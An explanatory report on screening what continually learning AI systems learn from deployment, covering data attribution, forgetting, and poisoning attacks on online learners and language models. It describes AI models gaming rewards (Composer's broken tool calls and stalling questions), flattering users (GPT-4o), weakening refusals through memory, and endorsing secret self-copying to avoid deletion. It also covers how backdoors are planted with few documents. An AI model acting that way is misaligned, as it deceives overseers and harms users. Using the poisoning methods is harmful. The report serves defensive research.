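# Screening deployment experience before an AI system learns from it

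## How deployment experience changes a model, and what screening it means

Deployment experience is anything an AI system could learn from after its release, including conversations with users, their ratings, the outcomes of tasks, the system's notes to itself, and updates from users' devices. Some systems use this experience to change how they behave later. A candidate is a single piece of experience (a datum) or a batch of them. A screen is a procedure that admits, holds back or rejects a candidate before the system learns from it. Admitting a candidate means using it to update the model or adding it to the model's stored memory.

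Screening requires predicting how learning from a candidate piece of experience would change the model's later behavior. Developers can read the candidate, compute a measure from it, or train a copy of the model on it and test the copy. These options differ enormously in the resources they require. Much of the theory comes from data attribution, the study of how much each training example contributes to a trained model's behavior.

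### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input text into an output. In most released models, the weights stop changing at release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, so evaluators test the same model that users later get. Developers do replace their models with new ones that may have learned from user feedback, but this happens in separate cycles, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* places weeks to months apart. An assistant may still seem to learn between cycles. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude remembers something about a user, it is looking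 up notes in a separate database, and its weights don't change.

A model that learns continually keeps updating while people use it. The Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Over the following months, some users object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot learns from whatever leaves users satisfied, it learns that complying usually satisfies them, and it refuses less often. The evaluators' report was accurate when they wrote it, but the weights they tested are no longer in use.

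Repeating the tests helps only in part. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan objects that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually, and that a model repeatedly given the same tests may adapt to them, especially if the test conversations are used to train it. How quickly a test result loses its value presumably depends on how often and how much the weights change, but neither Chan nor the Initiative measures the rate. Screening instead checks incoming material before it changes the weights.

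### How experience gets in

One way deployment experience changes a model is through supervised fine-tuning on conversations. The developer collects exchanges from deployment, keeps those worth imitating, and trains the model to give the recorded response to each prompt. The material to be screened is text that a person or another model can read.

In reinforcement learning on feedback, the model produces responses, a user or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may be an explicit rating or an implicit signal, such as whether a programmer kept the suggested code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that learns this way, with a tested new version as often as every five hours. Screening this experience means checking the score as well as the response, because a harmless response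 with a misleading score can still train the model toward the wrong behavior.

With text memory, the system saves notes or documents and places them in the model's input when they seem relevant, without changing the model's weights. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also counts changes to prompt templates, memory policies and document collections as learning, and recommends that developers keep versions of them as they would of a model. In practice, text memory is easier to undo than training because a developer who finds a harmful note can delete it. The Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

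Finally, in federated learning, devices compute updates on their own data and send only the updates to a central server. A phone keyboard might learn from its owner's messages without the messages leaving the phone. The server receives proposed changes to the weights but not the data behind them, so it cannot screen that data by reading it.

### What one update does

Training requires a number for how wrong the model is, called the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

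new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. A step normally uses a batch, a group of examples whose gradients the training program averages. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

A model with a single weight, w, can show the arithmetic. Its output for any input x is w times x, w starts at 1, and the loss is the squared error. The candidate z pairs the input 1 with the desired output 3. The model outputs 1, so the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss on z falls to 2.56.

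The model's answer to the input 2 has meanwhile gone from 2 to 2.8, although nothing in z concerned that input. The answer changed because the model uses the same weight to answer both inputs. A language model has vastly more weights, but each one also affects answers on many subjects, so training on one subject can change behavior on another. Such a change, outside the subject matter of the data that caused it, is a side effect.

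### The effect of a datum on behavior

Describing an effect requires a behavior measure, a number that summarizes how often or how strongly a model shows a given behavior on a fixed set of test prompts. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) builds its measure from a written description of the behavior and a list of prompts, most of which do not mention the behavior. A second model reads each response and scores it 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly the behavior appears, and the measure is the average score. If seven responses out of ten score 0, two score 0.5 and one scores 1, the measure is 0.2.

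The behavioral effect of a candidate z on a behavior measure B is then

effect of z on B = E[B(model updated on D plus z)] − E[B(model updated on D)]

where D is the other data in the update, both updates start from the same checkpoint, and E stands for the average over the randomness of training. A positive effect means that admitting z makes the behavior more frequent or stronger.

The definition is counterfactual because it compares two updates, of which the developer will carry out at most one on the real model. Work on data attribution mostly makes this comparison after training, by estimating how a trained model would have differed without a certain example. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the general problem as three steps (choose the data, train, measure the behavior) and the aim as a function that predicts the measured behavior directly from the choice of data. A screen needs such a prediction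 before training.

The average is needed because training is partly random. Software shuffles examples into batches, and in reinforcement learning the model also samples its responses randomly, so two updates on identical data can yield different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and call the difference between the two averages the "mean influence". In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs. The average can therefore hide an effect that matters to a developer, who deploys a model from a single run.

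Random variation between training runs also makes small effects very hard to detect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from starting weights and batch composition often overshadows the influence of a single example. Suppose a behavior measure varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a candidate shifts it by 0.1 points. A developer would need about 3,200 independent runs with the candidate and as many without it to bring the standard error of the measured difference down to half the effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, avoid this variation by defining an example's effect within one particular run. They hold the sequence of batches fixed and define the effect as the change that follows from removing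 the example from the step that used it. The result applies to that run and may not hold for another.

Even without noise, a datum has no fixed effect of its own, as the one-weight model shows. Let B be the model's answer to the input 2, and let D contain one other example, d, which pairs the input 1 with the answer 1.

| Starting weight and order of training | B without z | B with z | Effect of z |
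|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, z alone | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| w = 1, z and d in one batch | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| w = 1, a step on d, then a step on z | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| w = 1, a step on z, then a step on d | 2.0 | 2.64 | +0.64 |
| w = 3, z alone | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| w = 5, z alone | 10.0 | 9.2 | −0.8 |

If chance decides which of the two separate steps comes first, the expected effect is the average of 0.8 and 0.64, or 0.72.

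The change of sign in the last row also occurs in real training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on descriptions of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, an example about a dog helped it with sparrows. Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse on sparrows. Retraining the network without the dog example confirmed the pattern. A candidate's score computed on last month's checkpoint may therefore be wrong for today's.

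How much an example changes a model depends partly on the rest of the data, because examples can be redundant. *Simfluence* (2023) proposes a simulator of training runs in which an example can reduce a test loss by a certain fraction. If two examples each halve a loss that starts at 4, the first lowers it by 2 and the second by only 1. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which affects the final model strongly if it remains one of the few on its subject and more weakly if many similar texts follow. Later data can also affect how well a model retains what it learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on models that learned twenty facts in sequence. Using varied examples to teach the later facts substantially raised accuracy on the earlier ones, while changing the training data for the earlier fact itself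 had no clear effect. When an example is screened, there is no way to know what the model will learn after it.

The formula treats D as given, but a model that has learned from z behaves differently, so users respond differently and the next round of data changes too. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates the effect with later data held fixed from the effect when the changed model gathers its own. He proves that the two can have opposite signs, even for a learner that chooses between two options over two rounds. Rege's intuition is that a bad result can look harmful in the fixed record and yet be what steered the learner toward the better option. In general, the full effect cannot be calculated from fixed records alone. In the same simple setting, though, if the learning rate is small enough and the learner keeps trying both options, the gap between the two effects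 shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so the formula is a better guide when updates are small.

### Screening a datum, a batch or a checkpoint

A developer can screen each datum or a whole batch. Screening each datum is the most precise option because it discards only data that fail the screen, but one datum usually has a tiny effect, and the screen cannot detect what several data do together. A batch has a larger effect that is easier to detect, but if the batch fails, the developer must either find the data responsible or discard good data along with the bad.

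The third option is to finish the update on a copy and test the resulting checkpoint before it replaces the live model. This shows the updated model's behavior directly, but it requires running both the training and the tests. *RADE* (2026) uses a simple statistic to compare two consecutive versions, the share of requests on which they choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. If 12 requests in 1,000 change, the drift is 1.2%. Some of those changes may be improvements, and the statistic misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a correct one, so *RADE* also scores correctness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends tests built from past failures, followed by a staged release with automatic rollback, and acknowledges that this slows useful updates as well.

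Updates that each pass screening may still be unsafe in combination. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists this as an open problem, particularly where memories, weights and tools change together. Even without interactions between updates, small declines can add up. A rule that admits any update lowering the rate of proper refusals by less than half a percentage point would allow twenty updates to lower it by almost ten points. Comparing each checkpoint with the originally released model, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this gradual decline.

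### Content and effect

The content of a training example is what a reader finds in it, such as a topic, a claim, an insult or an instruction. Its effect is how training on it changes the model. Reading takes little effort, and it works when content and effect match, as when a conversation demonstrates the behavior the developer wants to avoid. But the two often differ. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets of about 150 prompts and responses that look like ordinary training material but produce an unrelated behavior. When machine learning researchers were given 64 datasets of varying difficulty, they correctly identified a behavior the data induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search favored data that would surprise a reader, the figure probably understates how well people would do on everyday data.

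Training on ordinary conversations can also have side effects. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) used WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models, as additional training data. The models' behavior drifted on exam questions that came with hints, even though the training included a measure to keep it steady.

Teaching a model a factual claim can also change its behavior. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-32B learned from 6,903 invented documents that a research consortium had found advanced language models to be moral persons. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the share of answers siding with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. In one of the test conversations about AI welfare, the retrained model endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion.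 Yet in five other scenarios, most set in a workplace, it behaved much as before. These findings are rough, since each scenario had only five conversations, but they show that results depend heavily on the choice of test prompts, because a behavior measure built from the workplace scenarios alone would have shown almost no effect.

### Attack and accident

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) names two ways continual learning could make a safe model unsafe. Malicious users may poison the data, or the model may lose its safety training by accident. Data poisoning means supplying training data to make the trained model behave as the supplier wants. A poisoner can study the screen and write data to pass it, so a screen's error rate on ordinary data is weak evidence of how well it performs under attack. The poisoner may also plant a backdoor, a behavior that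 appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A behavior measure may show no effect from such data unless the test prompts happen to include the trigger.

Training can harm a model even when no one supplies hostile data. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the weights that encode refusals have no special protection from it. Data that a developer chose with good intentions can also have bad effects. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased the model's dishonesty. Checks for suspicious accounts or coordinated submissions would not have caught this dataset, because its source was not suspicious.

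## Systems that learn from deployment, and what they have wrongly learned

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how programmers use it. In an account published on 26 March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer a coding model works on is much easier to simulate than the person directing the model. Training on real use avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce. Cursor had already used the method on another model, Tab.

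### Composer's five-hour cycle

At the start of each cycle, Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these interactions and convert them into reward signals, numbers that score what the model did. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

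Such a short cycle keeps training on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Training on an older model's actions is less stable and makes the model more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. A large batch dilutes the effect of any one interaction, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time to examine interactions one by one. The only pre-release check Jackson and colleagues describe is on the finished checkpoint. They expect feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks, with each judgment covering a complete result. A single misleading judgment could then matter more.

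Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or the number of users, so the size of these improvements is hard to judge. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are poor tests for faults in the reward.

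### Two faults in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The first case reported in Composer involved tool calls, the requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to produce invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

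Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 points, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and counts as 0. With these point values, breaking the call gives a higher average score whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

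When a model can influence which of its actions a screen rejects, it can learn to have its failures rejected. The original rule created this risk by screening out malformed data, which seemed useless for training. Anyone who adds a screen to reinforcement learning therefore has to decide what score a rejected example should receive.

The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged asking too many questions, so the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but only after the model had learned the habit. Jackson and colleagues do not say when or how they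 noticed the broken tool calls, and they do not say that pre-release evaluations caught either fault.

They argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object when it isn't, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. This works if users notice the fault and dislike it, as programmers do when code is missing, but much less well if they enjoy the fault.

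### User ratings and the sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that they can favor agreeable responses. Together, the changes in the update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

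A small change in weighting can change which response wins. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the other 20%, the honest response wins by 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 points. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering response wins by 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 points.

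The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Screening the changes separately would have missed this.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. The offline evaluations, which test personality as well as abilities such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no evaluation before release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable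 numbers and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly in the training data, they will also rate it highly in the test. A screen needs at least one measure of behavior that does not depend on the training signal.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

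In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, within a day of its release because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users, whereas OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update involves no hostile users.

### How unrewarded traits spread

No one at OpenAI set out to reward flattery. A trait can spread during reinforcement learning merely because it tends to occur in responses that score well. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the size of the change. In its simplest form, with reward in the place of reproductive success, it reads:

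change in a trait's frequency = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's responses are flattering and earn 0.6 points on average, while the other half earn 0.5. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.025, and the average reward is 0.55. If training scales each response's frequency in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering responses rises by the covariance divided by the average reward, from 50% to about 54.5%. After ten such rounds with the same rewards, it would be about 86%.

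*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a toy model, a table of probabilities for a limited set of actions. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but a second trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation reproduced these changes over time. If no action had the trait at the start, its frequency could not change.

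This suggests a way to forecast an update's effect on a trait with little computation. Once every response in a batch has a reward and a trait score, a developer can calculate the covariance between them before updating the model. But real updates do not follow the simple formula exactly, and the developer can only score traits they have already thought of.

Some traits may spread because they earn reward in many settings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader scores highly instead of the task it was given.

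Intuitively, general strategies get more practice than narrow ones. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in 100 updates. With 100 environments, that falls to 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced in all 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

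The prediction matters for models that learn from deployment experience, because that experience comes from many users with many kinds of task. Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, were more likely to follow their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both experiments compared earlier and later stages of training, so neither shows the effect of variety.

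### Three methods that learn from text

Composer and GPT-4o learned from scores, but much deployment experience contains no score, only the text of a user's complaint or a program's error message. Of the three research methods below, two can learn directly from such text, and the third can use either text or scores.

The first is self-distillation from users' follow-up messages. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, and here the teacher is the same model with additional information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take a conversation, the model's response and the user's next message. The output is a new set of weights. The method calculates how probable each token of the response was originally, then how probable it would have been if the model had seen the user's next message in advance.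 The training signal for token i is

signal = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability than it did before. If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, its signal is log(0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes the word less likely in similar conversations. When the user's follow-up is unrelated to the response, the signal is close to zero.

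Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the recorded responses in the same dataset lowered it to 18.9%, partly because some of the responses came from weaker models and many had displeased the users. The same conversations can therefore improve or harm a model depending on the training method, so a screen has to predict a candidate's effect under the method the developer will use.

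The method also adapts quickly to individual users. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries, the updated model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals, and that users could reward evasive or rule-breaking responses through repeated interaction.

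The second method turns experience into written lessons before training on it. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) start with records of a model's actions and the text that its environment returned. The model reads these records one at a time and adds what it has learned to a list of lessons. A frozen copy of the model then receives the lessons in its input, and the model trains to match the copy's responses without the lessons in its own input. This training builds the lessons into the model's weights, and the updated model can then collect new records.

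Dong and colleagues tested this on two text-based puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of puzzles unaided, 18.2% with the lessons in its input, and 21.4% after training on them. When raw records replaced the lessons, it solved only 7.8% after training. In the other game, Frozen Lake, a small model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, reaching 31.1% rather than 22.7%.

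The lessons are convenient to screen because a person can read a list of rules far more easily than thousands of game records. But Dong and colleagues did not select the best lessons or check them against correct answers, so a mistaken lesson could pass into the weights.

The third method, CLaaS (continual learning as a service), trains an agent while it is in use (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026, *CLaaS*). It learns from the agent's attempts at tasks and from rewards assigned by a program that checks the results. Training updates an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the main model. The system loads the updated adapter into the running agent without taking it offline. Real situations cannot easily be repeated, so the method is designed to need only one attempt at each task. It stores these attempts in a buffer and reuses them in several updates.

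In the test, another model kept trying to make the agent violate its instructions and changed its attacks as the agent improved. The untrained agent followed its instructions in 27.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% when its input included examples from earlier scenarios, and 75.2% when it used CLaaS with self-distillation. The experiment used only 100 scenarios of a single kind, so it shows fast adaptation to one problem but provides little evidence about side effects elsewhere.

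### Forgetting and the replay of old data

A model with two weights can show how catastrophic forgetting happens. It multiplies the first input by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the results. It has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, and its weights are (1, 0). It then trains on a new example, (1, 1), which should give 3. The gradients for the two weights are equal, so both weights rise by the same amount until they reach (2, 1). The new answer is correct, but the old input now gives 2 instead of 1.

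The model could have kept both answers, since the weights (1, 2) satisfy both examples, but training on the new example alone did not lead to those weights. If every update includes the old example too, training moves toward (1, 2) and the model keeps both answers. This method, called replay or rehearsal, is the most common remedy for catastrophic forgetting. Some other remedies penalize changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, which makes learning harder as the penalties build up. Others give each task its own weights, so the model must grow.

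Replay requires deciding which old data to keep. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) replaces real examples with a few synthetic ones, written so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the original data. The system compresses each new batch in the same way and merges it with the existing memory, so the memory never exceeds a fixed size. On streams of text to classify, this method scored 6.6 points higher than the best memory of real examples on a measure of accuracy over the whole stream.

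Stored data can also become too old. Fallah and colleagues tested one CLaaS training algorithm and found that performance improved as they let attempts stay in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the model had changed too much since it made the attempts. Self-distillation could still use attempts that were 50 updates old.

Replay complicates screening because a harmful attempt that enters the buffer can be used in many updates. Each update starts from a different checkpoint, so an estimate of the attempt's effect at the first update may not hold for later ones. Synthetic memories also complicate screening because they merge an example's influence with that of many others, so a developer who later finds the example harmful has no single item to delete.

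Training a model on its own responses also seems to reduce forgetting. Dong and colleagues compared their method with a version that trained on responses written by the copy with access to the lessons. The model trained with their method learned the game better and largely kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while that ability steadily declined with the other version. But a model could keep this ability while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

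### Misevolution in self-improving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which a self-improving agent develops in unintended and harmful ways. They studied changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. One coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, initially refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. After it accumulated memories of its earlier work, with no change to its weights, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

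In another of their examples, a customer-service agent's memory associates refunds with high ratings, and the agent begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for them. Each stored record may be accurate and harmless on its own, so a screen for false or offensive records would admit them all. The harmful lesson comes from the pattern across the records. To catch it, a screen would have to test how the agent behaves with the whole memory in place.

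## Poisoning of feedback and data streams

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message it blocked was not spam. Spammers can send the same reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. He does not say whether any worked. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors, raises the possibility that an attacker could similarly use feedback to gradually change the behavior of a language model that learns from its users, without breaking into the developer's systems.

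### What attackers can do, know and want

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. Users of a system that learns from deployment can rate its responses and write text that may become training data, and they can do either over many sessions. Limiting how much each account contributes helps, but Bursztein notes that black markets sell accounts and internet addresses, so the limit mostly raises the attacker's costs. Some attackers can use other methods, such as sending false updates from their own devices or planting notes in an agent's memory.

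A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design, the training settings and sometimes the defenses. A black-box attacker can only use the service as an ordinary user does. NIST explains that researchers assume white-box attackers mainly to test systems against the worst case. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot is usually much closer to a black-box attacker.

Some attackers want general damage, such as a classifier that makes more mistakes. Others want to teach the model one false claim or plant a backdoor in it. General damage is the easiest to detect because it lowers scores on almost any test. A test reveals a false claim only if it covers that subject, and a backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

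### Attacks on a stream

Someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose all the poison before seeing any result, whereas an attacker targeting a model that keeps learning can test each new version and adapt. If the model is updated every five hours, like Composer, the attacker can do this four or five times a day. However, later data from honest users may undo the effect of earlier poison.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, turned this situation into an optimization problem. A simple classifier sorts examples into two classes and takes one gradient step on each labeled example as it arrives. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can change up to K of its T examples. The learner restricts examples to a fixed range, so the attacker can't do all the damage with one enormous value. If f(w) measures how badly a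 classifier with weights w performs, the attacker has one of two goals:

semi-online: maximize f(w_T)

fully online: maximize f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)

In the semi-online setting, people use only the final classifier. In the fully online setting, they use the classifier while it learns, so the damage to every version counts. An assistant that keeps learning after release is closer to the fully online setting.

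Wang and Chaudhuri tested attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam email. The best attacks that accounted for the order of the stream did more damage than attacks designed for fixed datasets or attacks that simply reversed labels.

The most damaging positions depended on the goal and the learning rate. In the semi-online setting, attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, because later steps shrink the effect of earlier examples. In the one-weight model from the first section, with its learning rate of 0.1, each further step on an example with input 1 removes a fifth of an earlier example's effect, so about 11% is left after ten more steps. When the learning rate fell quickly, the attacks concentrated on the start, because the first few examples had most of the influence. Attacks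 in the fully online setting also tended to start early, when the damage could affect many later versions.

The semi-online setting and the fast-falling learning rate were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that in both cases the classifier depended too heavily on a few examples. They recommend methods that avoid this, such as averaging the weights over the most recent half of the steps, but did not test this defense.

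No real attacker knows the whole stream in advance. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who sees only the current model and the data so far. This attacker uses past data to predict future data, plans several steps ahead, changes one example and then plans again. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) points out that such planning must also account for how the attacker's own changes will alter the model. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution of the data. When the data come from a finite set, this limit halves each time the number of examples seen quadruples, so an attacker who watches for long enough can do nearly as well as one who knows the distribution. A chatbot's users have much less information, because they see neither its weights nor other people's conversations.

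The number of changed examples, K, also gives a way to grade defenses. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) counts a defense as weak if a simple attack succeeds with a small K, and as strong if no attack succeeds with any K.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison needed to attack a language model as a share of its training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much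 clean text as the smallest.

The simulated attacker controlled 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random through the training data, and aimed to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

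Fine-tuning, which is closer to how deployed systems learn, gave a similar result. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

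Both backdoors were fairly simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Other backdoors may need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes the small open model Qwen3-4B issue hidden tool calls. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not reveal whether the backdoor had been planted. A developer therefore can't assume that any particular number of poisoned examples is safe.

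For some attacks, the share of poisoned data does matter. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to make models generally favorable toward a person or institution. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. A reader who commented on their post suggested that ordinary data counteracts a broad change in attitude but not a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger. If this is right, honest users' data offers the least protection against narrow, hidden behaviors.

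### Auditing a random sample

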